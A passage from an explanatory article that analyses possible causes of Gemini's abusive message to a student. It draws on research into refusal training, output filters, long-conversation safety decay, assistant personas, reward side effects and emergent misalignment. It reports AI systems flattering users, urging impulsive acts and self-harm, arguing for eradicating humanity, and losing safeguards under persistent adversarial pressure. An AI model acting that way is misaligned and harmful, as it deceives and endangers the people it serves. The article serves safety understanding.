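| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning, the harmful ability was still closely entangled with the rest of the model. Preference training made it much easier to remove, and the reinforcement learning that followed (further training with rewards) changed little. The researchers suggest that safety training first builds a kind of gate that makes the model refuse, and later reorganises the ability behind it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the fine-tuned OLMo model, with a reduction of 39.7%.

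But the middle column barely changes. Once the researchers had disabled refusal, the fully trained model's replies were about as harmful as those of the model that had only been fine-tuned. Preference training made the ability to write harmful replies easier to remove, but did not remove it. It is therefore fair to say that the training "suppressed" the behaviour, and it may also have "reorganised" the weights.

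The evidence for reorganisation is also limited. It comes from comparing copies of existing models, not from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the training. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether DPO caused the change. The weights they found are necessary for much of the harmful output but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. A little further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harmful output, which suggests that the knowledge had survived. The separation was strongest in the larger Qwen models and absent in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights. The study did not include Gemini or any other model of comparable size.

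It is also uncertain whether unprompted abuse depends on the same weights. In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues studied models that comply with harmful requests. They separately studied models that began to give harmful replies to ordinary questions after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice, which is closer to what happened to Reddy. Removing the weights behind harmful compliance reduced this behaviour only occasionally, and much less than removing weights selected for this behaviour. So a model could be good at declining harmful requests and still have a separate problem that makes it hostile unprompted.

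### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training makes a model's behaviour depend heavily on how a request looks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to fix this. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although both asked for the same information.

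Their alternative, safe-completion training, grades what the model writes. A fine-tuning stage first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reward stage, one grader gives the reply a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

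Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed answer to a dangerous question gets h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The reward is highest when the model is as helpful as it can be within the rules, and low when it refuses without offering anything else.

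OpenAI tested this in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, its first production model to use the new method, but those models differ in many other ways. Automatic graders scored replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic.

In the controlled experiment, the new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Safe replies to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of just refusing. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones.

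The remaining unsafe replies were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Several outside reviewers judged each pair of replies to another 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version with refusal training. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

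These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own method, and human reviewers found a small safety gain in the controlled comparison. The new version also did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activities, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mostly to less severe failures.

A grader that evaluates the reply could give Gemini's message a safety score of 0 even though the prompt was harmless. A grader that only checks whether the model was right to help or refuse might miss the message, because it did neither. In this respect, the newer method of grading the reply is better suited to unprompted abuse.

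But the reward would help only if training included conversations in which such abuse might occur. OpenAI applies it to safety-related prompts in categories such as illegal activity or privacy, which would not normally include a true-or-false question about grandparents. The tests had the same restriction, since even the harmless prompts came from the safety-related set.

The formula also gives abusive and irrelevant replies about the same reward. If a student asks a quiz question and receives a soup recipe, h is about 0, so the reward is about 0 even though the recipe is safe. A tirade also gets about 0. Training should discourage both replies because a correct answer earns more. OpenAI may penalise abuse in other parts of its training.

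### Filters and false alarms

An output filter can check every reply, including replies to conversations the developer never thought to train on. It can block an abusive reply regardless of why the model wrote it. The main difficulty is that harmful replies are so rare that, even with a very accurate filter, most of the blocked replies will be harmless.

Suppose that one reply in 10 million is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. A billion replies then include 100 harmful ones. The filter catches 99 of them and misses one, but also blocks about a million harmless replies. If q is the share of replies that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly blocks, the chance that a blocked reply is really harmful is

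qc / (qc + (1 − q)f)

In this example the chance is about one in 10,000. For false alarms to be as rare as correct alarms, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless reply in 10 million.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold for blocking a reply, but the filter then misses more harmful replies. The table compares three invented settings, again for a billion replies of which 100 are harmful.

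| Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies blocked | Number of harmful replies missed | Number of harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 0.001% | 30 | 10,000 |

The best filter setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a message that tells a vulnerable person to die could lead to their death, while a false alarm may do very little harm. If the app drafts several replies, as Google described, it can discard a blocked draft and show another, and the user might never notice.

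A filter's false alarms are probably more common in some conversations than in others. Suppose that 1% of replies are about sensitive subjects such as violence or abuse, and that these account for 90% of the false alarms. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all replies, it would wrongly block 9% of those on sensitive subjects and only about 0.01% of the rest. If the model redrafts a blocked answer, the filter might block every new draft for the same reason. Social work and nursing students would have replies wrongly blocked much more often than other users, so a developer that wanted to help them would have reason to relax the filter.

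Misses are also unlikely to be random, because filters of this type normally give the same text the same score each time. A filter that catches 99% of harmful replies would therefore miss the same 1% every time. If Gemini's filter ran normally and let the message through to Reddy, it would probably have let the same message through to another user.

### Probability and severity in Google's filters

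Google offers filters to outside developers who use Gemini in their own programs through the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings* confirms that these filters block content according to the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. The page compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". A filter may be more confident that the first sentence is unsafe, although a reader may consider the second worse. Google had already described this rule in July 2024, four months before the incident.

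A filter that blocks only messages with a medium or high probability of being unsafe can pass a very harmful one. If it gave "Please die" a low probability, it would let the message through, however serious the consequences might be.

The rule doesn't apply to every Google service. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the version of the API for Google Cloud customers rates both probability and severity, and uses both by default. The page's sample program instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In one sample result, the filter gives the reply a harassment probability of 0.72 and blocks it. In another, for the same instruction and request, the probability is 0.0003. The results may come from different models, but they show that a filter's decision can depend on which reply the model writes.

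The definitions of harm have also changed since the incident. In July 2024, the API's harassment category covered negative comments about a person's identity or protected attributes, such as race or religion. Gemini's message attacked its reader as a "human", which is not a protected attribute, so it might not have counted as harassment then. It would have fitted the hate speech category, which at the time covered "rude, disrespectful, or profane" content, and arguably the category for encouraging harmful acts. By October 2026, the harassment category covered abusive and threatening content in general, which describes the message much better.

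In July 2024, Google's API by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, which Google justifies by the models' "inherent safety". Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by protections that always remain on, but places harassment among the adjustable categories. A developer who keeps the current defaults therefore relies mainly on the model's training to prevent abuse of users.

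None of these settings shows how Google had configured the Gemini app that Reddy used. The app may have had stricter filters, different categories or a rule that took severity into account. Google's published policy guidelines for the app describe the replies it should avoid but give no filter thresholds.

The Google Cloud documentation also explains that a filter gives the model no feedback when it blocks a reply. The weights stay the same, so the model remains just as likely to write a similar reply next time. When Google announced that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs", it could have meant a stricter filter, which would hide such replies from users, or further training, which could make the model less likely to write them.

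## Conversations unlike those used in training

Further training helps most with conversations that resemble the training examples. Reddy's long conversation, with its untidy final prompt, was probably unlike nearly all of Gemini's examples. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training.

### How a good average hides a failure

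Let x stand for everything a model receives before it replies, and f(x) for the chance that its reply to x breaks the provider's rules. If P(x) is how often x occurs, the average failure rate is

Σ P(x) × f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. After training, f stays the same as long as the developer keeps the same weights and settings. But P in use usually differs from P in training, because users don't write the way the training examples do. The average failure rate can therefore rise although the model has not changed.

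Suppose a chatbot fails every time on one kind of input and 0.01% of the time on everything else. If that kind makes up one in 100,000 training examples, it raises the failure rate in training from 0.01% to about 0.011%, an increase a developer would hardly notice. If it makes up one in 1,000 inputs in use, the failure rate there is about 0.11%, ten times as high as in training. Over a billion replies, this kind of input would cause a million failures.

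The training rate limits the rate in use, though often loosely. The rate in use can't exceed the training rate multiplied by the largest ratio between an input's frequency in use and its frequency in training. In this example that ratio is 100, so a training rate of 0.011% guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 1.1%. If some kind of input occurs in use but never in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

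Rare kinds of input also have little influence on training, because a kind that makes up one in 100,000 examples adds very little to the average penalty unless its own penalty is enormous.

Novelty alone is a poor explanation for a bad reply, because nearly every conversation is new. With only 100 kinds of prompt, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of twenty prompts, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Models handle most new conversations well, as Gemini did for nineteen replies. Explaining a bad reply by distribution shift therefore requires identifying which difference from the training data mattered, such as length or formatting, and showing that changing it changes the reply.

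### Longer conversations and worse answers

Of these differences, researchers have studied length most. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems. The models received each instruction either all at once or in small pieces, one per message, with another model playing the user. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces.

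Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours".

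The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Most of the loss was in reliability. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero helped much less than it did with single messages.

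The effect appeared in conversations of only two messages, so it doesn't require a long conversation. It is unclear how far it applies to Reddy, because each of his quiz questions was self-contained. Laban and colleagues write that tests with such questions make models look better than their own test does. They also measured wrong answers, and a model that gives a wrong answer doesn't usually insult the user.

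Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a loss of ability. This plausibly explains the drop when an instruction arrives in pieces, but it fits the Gemini message badly, because nobody would read a true-or-false question as a request for abuse, however unclear the instructions.

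### The model's own earlier replies

Long conversations differ from short ones both in length and in how much of the text the model wrote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated these differences using 2,973 finished conversations from the kind of test Laban and colleagues used. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

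This change also shortened the conversation, so for 264 conversations they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The improvement was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with long ones. Length therefore can't account for the improvement, and the content of the model's earlier replies mattered.

The average improvement was small, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the earlier replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier replies.

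Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had chosen conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference to its effect.

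The method would suit the Gemini conversation. Engineers could keep Reddy's twenty prompts, replace Gemini's nineteen earlier replies with neutral text, and check whether the hostile message became less likely. If it did, something in those replies contributed to it.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Wrong answers and harmful answers could have different causes, so safety tests are more relevant to policy-violating replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate program labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

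Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The share of safe replies kept falling even as the labelling program rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, which suggests that the earlier conversation had an effect. But a message can seem safe while the user is still pursuing a harmful aim, and Salmani and Lewis say they did not isolate the effect of length. Their simulated user also pressed for harmful content throughout, whereas Reddy did not in any visible prompt.

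OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT. In August 2025, it published *Helping people when they need it most*, about people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support*, OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's general explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer.

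The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so "degrade" is a slightly misleading word here. As the conversation grows, the input changes, and the safety training affects replies to this longer input less than replies to a short one. This is a distribution shift if the safety training consisted mainly of short conversations, as Salmani and Lewis say most does.

Later updates seem to have reduced the problem, although the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

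OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update that trained the model to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. In long test conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

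Li and colleagues often improved replies by removing part of the conversation history, while OpenAI improved them by training the model to take more account of it. A long conversation can apparently make replies worse by influencing the model too much or too little, so length alone doesn't explain a bad reply.

Microsoft met the problem much earlier, when it added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge* reported after the first week that, in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replying in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns.

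By Reddy's twentieth prompt, the conversation had passed the length at which Bing had trouble. Of the two proposed causes, confusion about the question could explain why Gemini answered neither quiz item, but not the abuse. Copying could produce abuse, but Reddy's tone was neutral, so Gemini would have had to copy an abusive tone from the subject of the quiz.

### The assistant as a trained character

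Distribution shift can explain why training has less effect on an unusual conversation, but not why Gemini wrote a coherent hostile message instead of continuing the quiz, repeating an earlier answer or producing gibberish. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many people and fictional characters. Later training makes one character, a helpful AI assistant, the usual one. On one account, the other characters remain available and an unusual conversation can move the model towards one of them, which might explain the hostile message.

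In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the replies that were in character.

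They then looked for the patterns that best distinguished the roles. In all three models, the main pattern ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' normal assistant replies were close to the consultant extreme on this pattern and somewhere in the middle on the other leading patterns.

The researchers defined the "assistant axis" more directly, as the average activity during normal replies minus the average activity over all the roles. A reply's position on this axis is the projection

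⟨h, v⟩

where h is the model's activity, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and the brackets mean that the corresponding numbers are multiplied and the products added up. A high value means that the activity resembles that of the normal assistant.

Part of this structure exists before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had only been pretrained towards the assistant's end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious purposes. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the models had already learned to predict.

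The researchers also simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant's end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI. Messages that asked a model to reflect on its own nature, or that disclosed emotional distress, tended to move it away. Editing requests, technical questions and other limited tasks kept it close to that end.

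The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous position. In these tests, an ordinary request could therefore bring a model back after it had drifted, and the drift did not simply increase with each turn.

This is some evidence against a slow drift in Reddy's conversation. His prompts were mostly editing requests and homework questions, the kinds that kept the tested models closest to the assistant. But none of the reported categories resembles his last prompt, and the study did not include Gemini. (Google does develop Gemma, which is a separate and much smaller family of models.)

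### Explanation or redescription

"The model switched to a hostile character" may only mean that the model wrote a hostile reply. If that reply is the only evidence for the character, the character can't explain it. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure the character separately, preferably before the reply, and show that changing it changes what the model writes.

Lu and colleagues used 2,750 opening exchanges, each of which put the model in some role. They followed each opening with harmful requests and compared the model's position relative to the assistant during the opening with the share of harmful replies afterwards. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Position can't fully explain the harmful replies, because an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave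 more of them. The role instructions also stayed in the conversation, so they could have caused both the position and the harmful replies.

Their other experiments changed the model's activity directly. In a method called activation capping, the software checks the position at each token and raises it if it falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 × v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

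The researchers applied capping to several layers of Qwen and Llama at once. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on a test that used role instructions to elicit them, without lowering the models' combined score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. They also replayed, with capping, the user messages from a conversation in which Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. This time, Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

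The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the difference in the replies came from the change to the model's activity. This answers the charge of circularity fairly well for the assistant itself. When the researchers pushed models towards the assistant, the models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis does not simply measure a tendency to refuse.

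The evidence that models move to a particular other character is weaker. The axis measures how far a model is from the assistant, not which character it has adopted. A model that leaves the assistant character does not necessarily become a hostile machine. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from the assistant, Llama and Gemma became mystical and poetic, while Qwen often invented a human biography.

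### Stories about hostile machines

The Gemini message does sound like a machine in a film. People rarely address each other as "human", and a reader on Slashdot signed the text "Agent Smith", after the program that despises people in *The Matrix*. Suppose that one in ten tirades by fictional machines addresses its target as "human", compared with one in 10,000 tirades by people. Seeing the word would then multiply the odds in favour of a machine's speech by 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

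This argument is about the style of the message and doesn't explain why the model produced a tirade. A model that has begun to write abuse might use "human" simply because the conversation is between an AI and a person. Another Slashdot reader thought the text resembled attacks on pensioners for using up resources without working. If so, the subject of the quiz would be the more likely source.

Stories about hostile machines could plausibly make such replies more likely. A model can imitate a kind of speech only if it has learned something about that speech, and developers tell assistants that they are AI systems, which may link them with fictional AIs. Lu and colleagues warn that an assistant built from many existing characters could acquire unwanted associations. But they did not vary the pretraining text, so their results don't show that these stories have any effect.

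A direct test would train two models from scratch on text that differs only in how many stories about hostile machines it contains. Researchers would then give both models the same assistant training and compare how often each became hostile in unusual conversations. The result is not obvious, because removing the stories might also remove text that teaches a model to recognise and avoid such behaviour.

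### Four hypotheses about Gemini's message

These findings suggest four things that may have made the hostile message likely: the length of the conversation, the malformed text of the last prompt, the repeated talk of abuse, and the model taking on the character of a hostile machine. None has been publicly confirmed. If the conversation included an instruction that the shared copy does not show, that instruction would explain the message without any of the four.

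If length was the cause, an equally long conversation about gardening should also have made a hostile reply more likely, and deleting the early exchanges should have made one less likely. Long conversations do affect models, but the visible replies did not steadily get worse before the twentieth. Long conversations are also common, so if length alone had a large effect, many more people should have received such messages.

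The last prompt differed from a normal question most obviously in its malformed text. If that text caused the reply, it should be able to trigger a similar one in a new chat, and cleaning it up should prevent such a reply even at the end of the long conversation. The posts on X that blamed spaces at the end of a prompt would fit this explanation, though they are weak evidence. But Reddy had pasted quiz questions with their numbering and answer options before, and Gemini answered them normally. The cause would therefore have to be something more specific, such as the blank lines or the two questions in one prompt.

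Talk of abuse could have made abusive words more likely, since models tend to continue with the subject and language of the preceding text. Niusha Shafiabady, an associate professor at the Australian Catholic University, similarly told Information Age that Gemini had produced content based on the conversation's negative theme instead of answering the question. This could also explain why the message calls the reader a burden. But the explanation has to account for Gemini's polite answers to all four questions about abuse, and for why the attack came after two questions about families and social networks.

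Engineers could tell these three hypotheses apart by running altered conversations through the same version of Gemini. The table shows whether a hostile reply should be likely in each conversation if only one of the hypotheses were true.

| Altered conversation | Length | Malformed text | Talk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen exchanges about gardening, then a tidy version of the last prompt | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
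| The last prompt exactly as pasted, in a new chat | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The four abuse questions, then a tidy version of the last prompt | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

"Likely" here means more likely than in a short, tidy conversation about something harmless, though the chance could still be small. The engineers could therefore compare the probability of the opening "This is for you, human" in each version. Preferably, they would also compare several other hostile openings, since a hostile reply might be worded differently.

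The causes could also have worked together. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in a billion in a short, tidy, harmless conversation, and that length multiplies this by 10, malformed text by 100 and talk of abuse by 100. With all three, the probability is one in 10,000. Removing either the malformed text or the talk of abuse lowers it to one in a million. No single factor would then be the sole cause, and each could be common in other conversations without producing many hostile replies. To find out whether the effects multiply, the engineers would need to test all eight combinations of the three factors.

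The hostile-machine hypothesis is about what happened inside the model, so it can be true along with any of the others. For example, the malformed text might have moved the model away from the assistant character. To test the hypothesis, engineers could instruct the same model to play a hostile machine, a hostile person and the normal assistant, and record its average activity in each role. They could then measure the model's activity at the end of Reddy's last prompt, before it began the reply.

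If the hypothesis is right, the activity at that point should already resemble the hostile machine's more than the assistant's or the hostile person's, and moving it back toward the assistant's should make the hostile opening much less likely. If the activity looks normal until the model has written "human", the opening words probably led the model to adopt the character, and the opening itself needs another explanation.

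## Training rewards that change behaviour elsewhere

Training unrelated to homework could also have made Gemini's hostile opening likely. A model uses one set of weights for everything it writes, so a developer who adjusts them to make a chatbot wittier may also change how it answers quiz questions.

### Why a change spreads

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the score of the word "goblin" is

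z = a + b × n

where a and b are weights, and n is 1 when the system prompt asks for a playful personality and 0 otherwise. The developer rewards the word only in playful conversations. There, a and b contribute equally to the score, so the training program raises both by the same amount. If it raises the score by 2, each weight goes up by 1. With other scores unchanged, the odds of "goblin" in playful conversations are then about 7.4 times as high as before. In ordinary conversations, where the developer rewarded nothing, they are still 2.7 times as high.

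The developer could stop the spread by penalising the word in ordinary conversations, which would lower *a* again. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model would also help, but only in the kinds of conversation that training includes. A developer who does not know about the habit has no particular reason to include the kinds it has spread to.

In a real model, many weights matter mostly in certain contexts, so a change trained in one context can spread to others almost completely or hardly at all. Developers depend on this spread to keep a chatbot polite in new conversations after it has learned politeness from a limited set.

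### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit through several versions. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins," according to Mother Jones (2026).

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few replies asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures show only that the habit had grown.

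The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, they had about 78 times as many mentions per reply as other replies did. This difference has more than one possible explanation, and OpenAI says the prompt itself partly accounts for the quirky style.

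OpenAI then examined the rewards by comparing training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with those words higher. (Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal.) Comparing replies to the same task removes differences between tasks, but it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because a reply that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. This makes little difference to training, which raises the probability of everything in a highly scored reply, including words that didn't raise the score.

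OpenAI does not give the size of the advantage, but a small one could be enough. Under the formula for reward training, an extra reward of 0.1 multiplies a reply's odds by about 7.4 if β is 0.05.

It is a well-supported inference that the reward caused the habit, but it is less certain that the habit then spread to other replies. OpenAI tracked mentions of creatures during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The two-weight model would produce this result if nearly all the change were in the shared weight a. Raising a by 1.1 roughly triples the frequency of a rare word, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. But another part of training that favoured creature words everywhere would also produce parallel increases. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such test. It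 writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer, which seems about right.

The last step in OpenAI's account is a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's replies as fine-tuning examples, so replies that mention goblins can teach the next model to mention them more often. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. How much the fine-tuning examples contributed to the habit is inferred.

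Training a model on a fair sample of its own replies should leave the rate of goblin mentions roughly unchanged, because the sample contains goblins about as often as the model writes them. The rate grows if the selection favours goblin replies, or if replies written in the Nerdy style become examples for ordinary conversations. For instance, if each round of selection multiplied the odds of a goblin reply by 1.5, a share of 1% would grow to about 5% after four rounds.

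GPT-5.5 provides some further evidence. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned these creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy replies from the comparison. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase, but a habit carried over through training could.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. If the goblins disappear from later models, that will support the explanation as a whole, but it won't show whether the reward or the examples mattered more, because OpenAI changed both.

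### Flattery that users liked

A year earlier, a reward had contributed to a more serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

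The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's user forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

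Changing the balance between two reward signals can change which reply scores higher, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.50. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, with 0.70 to the frank reply's 0.64.

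The update passed OpenAI's checks partly because none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the measurement used in the new reward. A model trained to earn approval should therefore do well in such a trial, whether or not its advice is good.

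Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch.

The evidence for the cause is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI describes what it changed and what followed, but gives no rates of flattery with and without the new reward. OpenAI was probably right that the update caused the problem, since the behaviour appeared with it, but it is much less certain which part was responsible.

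### Insecure code and hostile answers

The most relevant evidence on hostile replies comes from experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), when users then asked about other subjects, the model told them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

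*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in comparison models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. So neither training on code nor the security holes themselves were enough to cause it. The purpose that the examples implied for the code seems to have mattered.

This research deliberately excludes gibberish. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment (how harmless and ethical it is) and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The grading instructions class irrelevant replies as incoherent, so a clear tirade that ignored the question, like Gemini's, might not count as misaligned.

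Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer in any area made GPT-4o misaligned on 44 unrelated test prompts, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

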